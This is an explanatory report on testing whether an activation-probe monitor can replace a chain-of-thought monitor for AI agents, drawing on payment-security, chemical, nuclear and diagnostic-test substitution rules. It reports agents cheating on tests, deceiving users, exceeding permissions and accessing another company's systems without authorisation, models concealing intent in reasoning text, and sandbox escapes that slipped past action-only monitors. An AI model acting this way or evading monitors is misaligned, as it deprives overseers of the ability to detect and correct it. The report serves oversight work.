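# Testing whether a replacement AI safety monitor catches what the old one caught

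## The two monitors and why one might replace the other

Companies that build advanced AI systems use other programs, called monitors, to watch those systems for misbehaviour. The need has grown as developers deploy language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) as agents, which run commands, browse the web and write code over long tasks without anyone checking each step. An agent may make a mistake, attempt something it has no authority to do, or follow a strategy that nobody approved. Monitors depend on a property that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before their release, calls monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

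Much of this monitoring is done by reasoning monitors, which read the text that a model writes to itself while it works on a problem. That text is becoming less informative. One possible replacement is an activation monitor, a small classifier that works on the numbers inside the model instead of the words it writes. A developer who makes that switch needs to know whether the new monitor catches what the old one caught.

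### What a reasoning monitor reads

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each step allows too little computation to solve a hard problem, so models write down an intermediate result and take it in again as input for the next step. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down the working in a maths problem. These notes are called the reasoning text, or chain of thought.

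*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, distinguishes two reasons why the notes might reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a stack of layers in one direction, and only the written tokens carry results from the late layers back to the early ones, so a long enough chain of steps must pass through the text. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even on tasks that do not require it. Propensity is the weaker support, because a model could lose the habit without losing any ability.

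Developers usually reward a reasoning model based only on its final result, so its written reasoning may contain things it has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat.

The monitor is usually a second language model. A developer gives it instructions describing the misbehaviour to look for, along with the transcript, which consists of the task, the reasoning text, and the commands and outputs. The model returns either a yes or no or a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 10. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software can block the action, substitute a safer one or send the transcript for closer review. Sometimes the reasoning states the misbehaviour openly, as in the examples Korbak and colleagues cite, which contained "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". This kind of monitor needs only a general ability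 to read, not training examples of misbehaviour. A human reviewer can check its alarm against the passage that triggered it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs. But the reasoning text is an incomplete record. Even on a hard task, a model may write down only the innocent part of its reasoning.

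### How an activation monitor works

Each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token the model processes. In a large model, each list contains thousands of numbers. Activations exist whether or not the model writes anything about its reasoning. An activation monitor, or probe, is a classifier that takes them as input.

The simplest version is the linear probe. The developer picks a layer and records the list of activations (the activation vector) at every token of a transcript. The next step, pooling, turns those many vectors into one, for instance by averaging each position over all the tokens. The probe then multiplies each pooled number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

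score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the pooled activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is the constant. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a toy model has three activations per token, and a transcript of two tokens produces the vectors (1, 0, 3) and (3, 2, 1). Their average is (2, 1, 2). With weights (0.5, −1, 1.5) and a constant of −1, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 2, so a monitor with a threshold of 1.5 raises an alarm. A second transcript with average activations (2, 3, 1) scores 1 − 3 + 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 and passes.

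The way a probe pools its token scores can determine what it misses. Scored separately, the first token in the example gets 4 and the second gets 0. If that first token appears in a transcript of 200 tokens where all the others score 0, the average is 0.02, far below the threshold. Averaging could therefore miss an agent that works for hours and misbehaves for one line. Using the highest token score instead would still raise the alarm, but it would also give long, harmless transcripts more chances to trigger a false one.

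To set the probe's weights, a developer collects transcripts, labels each one as misbehaviour or harmless, and runs a standard statistical procedure, such as logistic regression, that adjusts them until the misbehaviour transcripts score high and the harmless ones score low. What the probe detects therefore depends on the labelled examples, whereas a reasoning monitor works from a written description. The probe also outputs only a number, so a reviewer has no passage to check.

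A linear probe takes very little compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes could also substantially outperform simply asking a language model for a verdict, given enough training data. Enough data may be hard to get for rare kinds of misbehaviour, of which a developer may have only a handful of real examples.

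### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

A monitor's detection rate is the share of misbehaviour cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. If a test set holds 40 transcripts with misbehaviour and 1,000 without, and a monitor flags 30 of the 40 and 10 of the 1,000, its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise either rate but never reduce it, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

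Researchers often report a third figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two bad cases score 2 and 0.5, and three harmless ones score 1, −0.5 and −1.5. The bad case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it covers every possible threshold, including many that would produce far more false alarms than a developer could tolerate. Two monitors with the same AUROC may therefore perform quite differently at the threshold the developer uses.

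### Why developers are discussing a replacement

On 2 December 2026, AISI published measurements from its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

AISI's researchers tested how well models solve mathematics problems without written working, and rated each problem by how long a high-level competition student would need. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about 6. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a broader set of tasks and puts the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time, without written reasoning, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range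 is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the set. The same group's median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. It is unclear how far skill at silent mathematics carries over to planning sabotage, but the argument from necessity covers only tasks too hard to do without written reasoning, and there are now fewer of those.

AISI's other measurement tested whether models could control their reasoning text by telling them to leave specified content out of it. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models under explicit instruction and gives no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning text even when told that a monitor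 was reading it, and judged the ability unlikely to pose a major risk at that point.

Falling back on monitoring actions alone also looks worse than it did. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while an action-only monitor watched. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But the 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

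Developers have reported the same trend in their own models. OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which The Stack quotes, describes "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with previous models. Tomek Korbak, by then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in response that reasoning monitoring "has no good substitute now".

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), examines how each stage of building a model affects silent reasoning and control over the text. Silent reasoning improves with some changes of architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Control over the text can increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues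 call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale up. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence on perplexity.

The perplexity result is the most worrying because developers can choose not to adopt a risky architecture, but the first stage of training is meant to improve text prediction. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that Astra's architecture caused its decline in monitorability and attributes the decline to greater capability. If that is right, even careful developers will struggle to avoid it.

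Activation monitors may not be ready to fill the gap. In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. They considered white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. This judgement covers a wide range of techniques. Linear probes are among the simplest, and developers had begun to use them in some products, according to Taylor's summary of the study.

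In the early systems that Anthropic and Google DeepMind described, a probe screens traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that both systems look for misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or hacking, and that neither addresses misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI does use probes to detect model misbehaviour. Its internal system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, then further automated investigation and human response. In a system like this, probes can replace the reviewer without anyone deciding that they should. If the reviewer depends on reasoning text and that text becomes less informative, the probes do more of the detection by default.

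### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Some researchers would rather preserve the readable reasoning that the old monitor relies on than look for a substitute. Korbak and colleagues argue that this reasoning is a rare opportunity for oversight, and that tools for interpreting a model's internals need further breakthroughs before developers can rely on them to oversee agents. They ask developers to measure how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and weigh them in decisions about training and release. A developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became opaque during training, or reconsider an architecture that does less of its reasoning in text.

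Part of this is limiting how much training rewards a model for reasoning that passes the monitor. An OpenAI paper of March 2025, *CoT Monitoring*, found that a little of this pressure improved behaviour, but with too much the model went on cheating and hid its intent in the text. Developers may also be able to train for monitorability directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning text had become harder to monitor. In models without this problem, it also helped probes predict unsafe responses, so work on keeping the text readable need not weaken activation monitoring.

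Korbak and colleagues support preservation but warn that firm commitments to protect reasoning text in its present form could rule out better safety methods, including some that train the reasoning directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an association of AI developers, takes the same position. The findings on perplexity also suggest that restraint may slow the decline without stopping it. Even so, a developer who expects to switch eventually has a practical reason to preserve the reasoning monitor, because while it still works, its catches can be used to test its successor.

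Two monitors can have equal detection rates but catch different cases. A developer who compared only the rates would see no loss from switching, even though the new monitor would miss some misbehaviour that the old one caught.

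## What security, engineering and medicine require of a replacement

Chemical plants, nuclear power stations and shops that take card payments work under written rules when they replace one safeguard with another. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a new diagnostic test might replace an old one. None of these rules were written for AI monitors, but they cover matters that a comparison of detection rates leaves out, such as whether the new safeguard can fail in ways the old one could not.

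### Compensating controls in computer security

A compensating control is a safeguard that an organisation uses in place of a required one. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) sets out when businesses that handle card data may use one. The business must first show that a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must then match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and address any extra risk from not meeting the original. It also has to work from now on, so a company cannot use one to make up for a required task it skipped two quarters ago.

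The substitute must also go "above and beyond" the standard's other requirements. In the standard's example, a company cannot meet the requirement to encrypt the passwords that administrators send when they log in over a network. It may not substitute its practice of locking out intruders, because the standard already requires that and a lockout does not stop someone from reading a password in transit. A company waiting for a vendor's security patch could meet this rule by isolating part of its network, letting only the necessary devices reach the vulnerable interface, and watching all traffic to it for intrusions.

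AI developers could easily make the password mistake. Suppose a developer runs a reasoning monitor and a probe side by side, then removes the reasoning monitor and calls the probe its replacement. The probe was already running, so the developer has added nothing and now misses the cases that only the reasoning monitor caught.

In *All About INFI*, O'Connor and Bloomfield of the PCI council state that business convenience does not count as a "constraint" and that poor planning is not a valid reason for a compensating control. A developer has a real constraint if its model no longer writes informative reasoning, but not if it just wants to save the cost of running a second language model over every transcript. The case is harder if the developer's own training taught the model to keep its intentions out of the text, as happened in OpenAI's 2025 experiments, because an assessor might well call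 that poor planning.

Organisations that could meet a requirement but prefer to do it another way can use a separate route, the customized approach. This takes more work, because the organisation must analyse the risk of each control it designs, test the control and keep evidence that it works. An outside assessor then devises further tests. In its 2026 guidance, summarised in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, the council recommends this route only for organisations with robust risk management. On either route, an assessor who helped to design a control may not assess it, and the documentation must make sense without unwritten background knowledge. Assessors re-examine every compensating control at each annual assessment.

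The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more permissive. Its 2020 publication *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B) allows an organisation to use a compensating control when the standard one is technically infeasible, not cost-effective or harmful to its mission. The developer who wanted to save money could therefore qualify. The organisation looks first in NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, and goes elsewhere only if nothing there is suitable. It must explain why it could not implement the original control and how the substitute meets the same need, then assess the risk and accept it. The aim is "equivalent or comparable protection", which may require more than one substitute. For example, a small organisation without enough staff to divide sensitive duties might use more frequent audits, targeted training or stricter personnel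 screening instead.

NIST also recommends judging controls as a set, because the failure of one may do no harm if others still provide the protection, and because one failure may cause another. The value of a probe as an AI monitor therefore depends partly on which other monitors remain.

### Replacement in kind

The US safety rule *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119) draws a simpler distinction, between replacements in kind and other changes. It defines a replacement in kind as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". A plant can swap a worn valve for another built to the same specification without a special procedure.

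For any other change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the plant must follow a written process called management of change. Before making the change, it has to address five things:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to operating procedures
- the time period the change needs
- who must authorise it

The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting, and update any safety documents the change has made out of date. The rule applies the same maintenance requirements to monitoring devices, sensors and alarms as to tanks and pumps.

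Giving a reasoning monitor's instructions to a newer language model might count as a replacement in kind if the new model reads the same text and returns the same sort of verdict. Switching to an activation monitor would not, because the input, how the developer sets up the monitor and the form of the verdict all change.

Of the five considerations, AI developers are probably most likely to overlook operating procedures. Reviewers who used to check an alarm by reading the suspicious passage will need another way to decide whether the alarm is false. Without one, they may start dismissing alarms they cannot explain, and the probe's measured detection rate will overstate what the whole system stops.

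### The nuclear change test

Operators of US nuclear plants can make many changes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Section 50.59 of title 10 of the federal regulations (*Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR) sets the limit. Operators compare each change with the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates how accidents and malfunctions could unfold. An operator needs a licence amendment from the NRC if a change meets any one of eight criteria.

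Four of the criteria cover changes that cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be. Two more cover changes that make possible an accident of a different type from any in the report, or a malfunction of important equipment "with a different result". The last two protect the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis.

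Any single criterion is enough to require approval, so an operator cannot trade one against another. A change that made every known type of accident rarer would still need approval if it created the possibility of a new type. When two monitors are compared by detection rate, however, a probe that catches more cases overall counts as an improvement, even if it also introduces a failure that nobody had considered.

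The wording on malfunctions used to be stricter. The earlier rule, reproduced in the Federal Register (1999), required approval for a change that created the possibility of any malfunction "of a different type". A 1999 NRC paper explains that the agency's staff proposed allowing such changes without approval if the plant had already evaluated the result of the malfunction. The present rule refers to the malfunction's result.

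That distinction is useful for monitors, because a probe will malfunction in different ways from a reasoning monitor. A reasoning monitor can miss a case because the model's intention doesn't appear in its text, and a probe can miss one because the behaviour looks nothing like its training examples. Either way, one bad transcript gets past, and the next safeguard has a chance to stop it. But if an update to the model shifts its activations so that every transcript scores below the probe's threshold, the probe stops working on all traffic at once, without raising an alert. A reasoning monitor would usually keep working after the same update, as long as the model still wrote readable text. A developer borrowing the nuclear test would want to find failures like this before the switch and decide how to detect them.

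A revision to the guidance on applying the rule, recorded in an NRC document, added another relevant question: does the change reduce redundancy, diversity or defence in depth? Replacing a reasoning monitor with a second probe on the same activations would keep the number of monitors the same but probably make them less diverse.

Even when a change needs no approval, the operator must keep a written evaluation explaining why and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing section 50.59 in two ways. Operators could use numerical risk results to show that an increase was no more than minimal, and those with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could change some of those methods without prior review. Neither change was final by late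 October, when the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the same executive order, on a different subject (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). As Nuclear News describes them, the proposals would not change the two novelty criteria.

### Replacement, triage and add-on tests in medicine

Medical researchers have worked out how to choose the right study for a new test. Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006), in *Comparative accuracy*, observed that most studies of diagnostic accuracy examined a new test without comparing it with existing ones. They proposed deciding first what role the test would play:

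- **Replacement:** The new test takes over from the old one. Most centres, for example, now use magnetic resonance imaging for spinal cord injuries instead of myelography, an older X-ray method.
- **Triage:** The new test comes first and decides who goes on to the old one. Doctors use the Ottawa ankle rules, a simple checklist, to identify patients who do not need an X-ray.
- **Add-on:** The new test comes after the old one, often for a limited group. A hospital might reserve an expensive PET scan for cancer patients in whom ultrasound and CT found no distant spread.

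An activation monitor could play any of these roles, and each carries a different risk. In a replacement, the developer loses whatever only the old monitor caught and gains whatever only the new one catches. In triage, the reasoning monitor never receives the transcripts that the probe clears, so the system misses any that the reasoning monitor would have flagged. An add-on probe that looks for extra cases adds false alarms but loses no existing catches, because the reasoning monitor still checks every transcript first.

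This is why the studies differ. Checking whether a transcript contains misbehaviour takes expert time, and Bossuyt and colleagues show that each role allows a different saving of that time. The table applies their reasoning to monitors.

| Role of the activation monitor | Transcripts that experts need to check | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Those that either monitor flags | Catches lost and gained, and the change in false alarms |
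| Triage | Those that only the reasoning monitor flags | Catches lost |
| Add-on | Those that only the activation monitor flags | Catches gained and false alarms added |

The saving limits what a study can measure. In one study that Bossuyt and colleagues describe, researchers compared a self-collected swab test for human papillomavirus with the standard smear test. They carried out the definitive examination only on women who tested positive on at least one of the two. They could compare the tests, but they could not calculate the detection rate of either because they did not know how many cases both had missed.

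The same arithmetic applies to monitors. Suppose experts confirm 60 cases that both monitors flagged, 20 that only the reasoning monitor flagged and 15 that only the probe flagged. The reasoning monitor caught 80 and the probe 75, so the probe's detection rate is about 94% (75/80) of the reasoning monitor's. Replacing the reasoning monitor with the probe would still lose 20 cases. The number of cases that both monitors missed could be five or 500. To find out, the developer would have to check transcripts that neither monitor flagged, or plant known misbehaviour in the test set.

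Bossuyt and colleagues prefer to give both tests to the same patients, which makes the comparison fair and may require fewer people. When the tests interfere with each other, they recommend randomly assigning patients to one test or the other. Two monitors can normally evaluate the same transcript without interfering, but interference is possible in live use. For example, if the reasoning monitor blocks an action halfway through a task, the probe never receives the rest.

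Knowing which role a monitor played also helps in judging published evidence. The early Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems, for example, used probes only for triage. A triage probe can raise many false alarms because the next stage filters them out. A probe working alone would need a higher threshold and would catch less, so success at triage is weak evidence that the same probe could work alone.

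Bossuyt and colleagues note that a test's role can change with circumstances. A triage probe gradually becomes a replacement, without having been tested as one, if the second-stage language model relies on reasoning text that becomes uninformative.

Medical researchers still use these roles. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (2026) recommends that studies state the role of a new test and the rule for combining results, such as whether one positive is enough or all tests must agree. It also suggests reporting how strongly the tests' results are correlated. *Targeted test evaluation* (2019) adds a fourth role, a test that creates a new clinical pathway, such as screening for a condition nobody screened for before. A probe for misbehaviour that never shows up in reasoning text would fill this role, and the old monitor's catches would not help test it.

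Researchers do not always follow good methods for comparing tests. *Reporting of test comparisons in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Vali, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 100 studies that compared tests. Thirty-six did not state the comparison as an aim. The reviewers could not tell whether the people interpreting one test already knew the result of the other in 40 of the 59 studies where this mattered. AI developers can avoid both problems with little effort by writing down the comparison in advance and hiding each monitor's verdicts from anyone reviewing the other's alarms.

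### A completed worksheet

The PCI Security Standards Council supplies a six-field worksheet for any organisation that uses a compensating control. The version below is for an imaginary developer who wants to replace a coding agent's reasoning monitor with an activation monitor.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Constraints | The new version of the agent writes down less of its reasoning. On the same test tasks, the reasoning monitor catches a smaller share of misbehaviour than it did with the previous version. Both measurements are attached. |
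| 2. Definition of compensating controls | A linear probe scores every transcript. When a score passes the threshold, the software pauses the agent and alerts a human reviewer. To make up for the lack of a written explanation, the software highlights the tokens with the highest scores. |
| 3. Objective | Original control: stop the agent before it cheats on tests, exceeds its permissions or deceives the user. New control: the same for cheating and permissions. The developer has only 12 real examples of deception for training, so the probe covers deception only in part. |
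| 4. Identified risk | The probe may miss misbehaviour unlike its training examples. Reviewers may find its alarms harder to judge. A model update may make its weights useless. It may miss the same cases as the action-only monitor that remains. |
| 5. Validation of compensating controls | Both monitors judge the same labelled transcripts at the same false-alarm rate. The developer fixes the largest acceptable loss of detection before the test. Further tests cover unfamiliar behaviour and deliberate evasion. A team that did not build the probe runs all of them. |
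| 6. Maintenance | Both monitors run on the same traffic for a period before the switch. The team retests the probe after every model update. A named person can bring the reasoning monitor back. |

The form begins with constraints, but a developer would do better to start with the third field, since nobody can judge a substitute without knowing what it is supposed to achieve. In this example, that field also shows that the substitute only partly covers deception. The payment standard lets the new control's stated objective differ from the original one, but the substitute must still meet the intent of the original requirement, and partial cover doesn't. The developer would have to add another control for deception or keep the reasoning monitor for it.

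The first field is also open to question, because it establishes only that the reasoning monitor has got worse. That is a good reason to add a probe, but removing the monitor needs a stronger one, since a weakened monitor may still catch things that nothing else does. If the monitor costs little to run, the entry as written supports adding the probe more than it supports replacing the monitor.

Most of the work is in filling in the fourth and fifth fields. At this stage the developer can list the risks but cannot tell how large they are. An assessor who had to understand the document without help would not accept "we tested the probe and it performed well". The independence rule also matters here, because a team that builds a probe chooses its training examples and is likely to test it on the kinds of misbehaviour it already had in mind.

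### Unwritten purposes and changing models

The safety and security rules all depend on a written statement of what the original safeguard is for. Payment requirements come with a stated objective or purpose, chemical equipment has a design specification, and a reactor has its safety analysis report. A reasoning monitor has its instructions, but these may describe only part of what it does. A language model told to look for cheating on tests may also flag an agent that mentions copying a colleague's password. The developer comes to depend on such catches without having asked for them. A probe trained to meet the written objective could do so completely and still miss these cases. The developer can infer some of this unwritten purpose from the monitor's past catches, but not the part that covers misbehaviour that hasn't happened yet.

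The rules also assume that the protected system mostly stays the same while its safeguards change. An annual review suits a payment network better than an AI agent whose developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. Each new model can change both the misbehaviour and the activations that the probe was trained on, so a validation result may be out of date within months. Unlike a chemical leak or a disease, a model can also learn during training to avoid detection.

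Frequent changes also make it harder to decide what to compare the new monitor with. Under section 50.59, the safety analysis report includes the changes already made, so the operator compares each new change with the plant as it now stands. A developer who did the same with monitors could accumulate small losses. If each of five successive replacements kept 97% of its predecessor's detection rate, the last would have about 86% of the original monitor's. The reasoning monitor is also already declining, so a probe that matches it today may catch far less than the monitor did a year ago. The developer therefore needs a fixed record of what the old monitor caught when it was working well.

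## Listing what the old monitor catches and collecting test cases

The developer should list what the old monitor caught while the people who investigated its alarms still remember them. The list supplies test cases, but only of the kind the old monitor could catch, so the developer also needs other sources.

### Building the inventory

Most entries will be confirmed alarms, which a reviewer checked and judged to be real misbehaviour. The list should also include near misses, such as cases where the monitor's score fell just below the threshold or where the agent wrote about breaking a rule but didn't break it. Other entries come from incident investigations, which begin with damage or a complaint instead of an alarm.

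An incident may have gone unnoticed only because no monitor was running, so the developer should run the old monitor over the transcripts from these investigations. In 2026 OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity had it been running. If the old monitor flags such an incident in a rerun, the developer should add it to the list of the monitor's catches.

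Each entry needs the full transcript, the version of the agent, the monitor's instructions and score, and the reviewer's reasons. The developer should also keep a working copy of every version of the agent, because if nobody saved the activations at the time, the only way to recover them is to run the same version over the same transcript.

The developer then sorts the cases by behaviour, severity and the evidence that gave them away. Some entries for an imaginary coding agent might look like this:

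| What happened | Behaviour | Severity | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a test that its code had failed | Cheating on tests | Medium | The command |
| The agent wrote code that works only for the three inputs in the test | Cheating on tests | Medium | The reasoning text, which mentions the three inputs |
| The agent logged in with a password it found in a colleague's file | Exceeding permissions | High | The command |
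| The agent told the user that it had run every test | Deceiving the user | Medium | The reasoning text and the final message, which disagree |
| The agent considered switching off the activity log, then left it on | Exceeding permissions (near miss) | High | The reasoning text |

Severity should reflect the harm the agent could have done, because an effective monitor stops most incidents before they cause harm. Each entry should also name the incident it belongs to, because one faulty tool can set off hundreds of nearly identical alarms. Otherwise a replacement could appear to perform well because it caught the same incident 300 times.

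Sorting by severity matters because mild cases will probably fill most of the list. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes a monitor that has reviewed tens of millions of coding-agent sessions inside OpenAI. The most common problems included getting around restrictions, deception and hiding uncertainty, and each affected less than 1% of traffic. Sabotage and scheming appeared only in synthetic tests. A system like this could produce thousands of mild cases and none of the worst kind, so a single detection rate would describe only the mild ones.

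### Measuring what the reasoning text added

A reasoning monitor usually sees the agent's actions too, so some of its catches never depended on the reasoning. Reviewers cannot easily tell which ones, because actions look more suspicious to someone who has already read the motive. A more reliable method is to run the monitor on every case three times: with only the actions, with only the reasoning text, and with both. Each run should use the same monitoring model and description of misbehaviour, and include the agent's task. OpenAI's reasoning-only monitor, for example, also sees the agent's inputs, according to documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

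In the earlier example, the reasoning monitor had 80 confirmed catches, and the probe also flagged 60 of them. Suppose the three runs on those 80 cases give these results:

| Flagged from actions only | Flagged from reasoning only | Flagged from both together | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 32 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 |

The monitor can catch 44 of the 80 from the actions alone. It needs the reasoning text for the other 36. For four of those, it has to compare the reasoning with the actions, as it would with the agent that lied about running every test.

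A replacement most needs to catch those 36, since an action-only monitor can still catch the other 44. The probe's 60 catches give it an overall retained coverage of 75%, whichever cases they are. They might include all 44 but only 16 of the 36, which is fewer than half of the cases that needed reasoning text. Or they might include all 36 and 24 of the 44, in which case an action-only monitor could catch everything the probe missed.

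The action-only run should be compared with some very simple rules. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions with added hints that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly distinguished the answers that had changed from those that had not. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the test gave no evidence that the reasoning text had helped.

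Reasoning text can also make a monitor worse. Davies and Bearman warn that an agent's plausible justification for its actions can mislead a monitor even when the agent doesn't intend it to. The developer should therefore look for cases that the monitor flags from the actions alone but passes after reading the reasoning. The table has no such cases because it contains only those that the full monitor caught.

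Some developers already publish comparisons of this kind for their test tasks. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind report results for all three versions, while Anthropic reports results with and without the reasoning text. The companies use different tasks and metrics, so these figures can't be used to compare how useful each company's reasoning text is. The test setups may also differ from the monitors in use, which is another reason for a developer to score its own past cases.

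### How OpenAI measures monitorability

With past alarms, the developer has to rely on a reviewer's opinion about what the agent was doing. OpenAI's research paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, uses test tasks where the experimenters have better evidence. It has three kinds of evaluation:

- An **intervention** evaluation changes something in the task, such as adding a hint, and asks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the model.
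- A **process** evaluation asks how the model reached its answer, for example which method it used on a maths problem.
- An **outcome-property** evaluation asks whether the result has a certain property, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task that has no honest solution.

The paper's metric is g-mean². In standard usage, the g-mean is the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases that a monitor doesn't flag, so its square is the product of the two. A monitor that flags everything or flags nothing scores 0. The monitor in the first section, with a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would score 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.7425.

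The metric is useful for tracking models over time but is a poor basis for choosing a replacement. A monitor with a detection rate of 82.5% and a false-alarm rate of 10% also scores 0.7425, but it would give reviewers ten times as many false alarms.

Intervention evaluations need a correction, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, set out the arithmetic for a closely related score:

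minimum share due to the hint = (rate with hint − rate without hint) / rate with hint

score = share of hinted answers flagged / minimum share due to the hint

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 runs (20%) without the hint and 18 of 30 (60%) with it. The hint then accounts for at least two-thirds of the 18 answers, since (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 is about 0.67. If the monitor attributes 9 of the 18 to the hint, it has flagged half of them, and its score is 0.5/0.67, or 0.75. The score cannot go above 1. Unlike g-mean², it doesn't penalise false alarms, so the false-alarm rate should be reported with it.

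Wang and colleagues used this score on looped models, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing each token, so they do more computation without writing it out. They told a small open model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, to conceal the hint. When they doubled the number of loops from four to eight, its score on logic problems fell from 77.9% to 41.8%. Scores also fell on science and engineering problems but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. The looped models they tested were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The uneven decline matters for an inventory because reasoning text may stop being useful for one kind of misbehaviour while remaining useful for others. The developer should therefore repeat the three runs for each behaviour and each new version of the agent.

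In later OpenAI results, even monitors with the full context did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, according to the Astra documentation quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Seeing the actions therefore did not make up for what was lost in the reasoning text.

OpenAI has also corrected a flaw in its method. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the test data and a new way to exclude unreliable problems. Each intervention problem involves 30 runs with the change and 30 without it. The original method kept every problem where the change appeared to make the behaviour more common. When a change had no effect, the behaviour would still appear more common about half the time by chance. The monitor then lost marks for failing to detect an influence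 that did not exist.

The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to be credible (more than 1.96 times its standard error) and scores the monitor on the remaining 40%. If fewer than 10% of problems qualify, OpenAI does not report a result.

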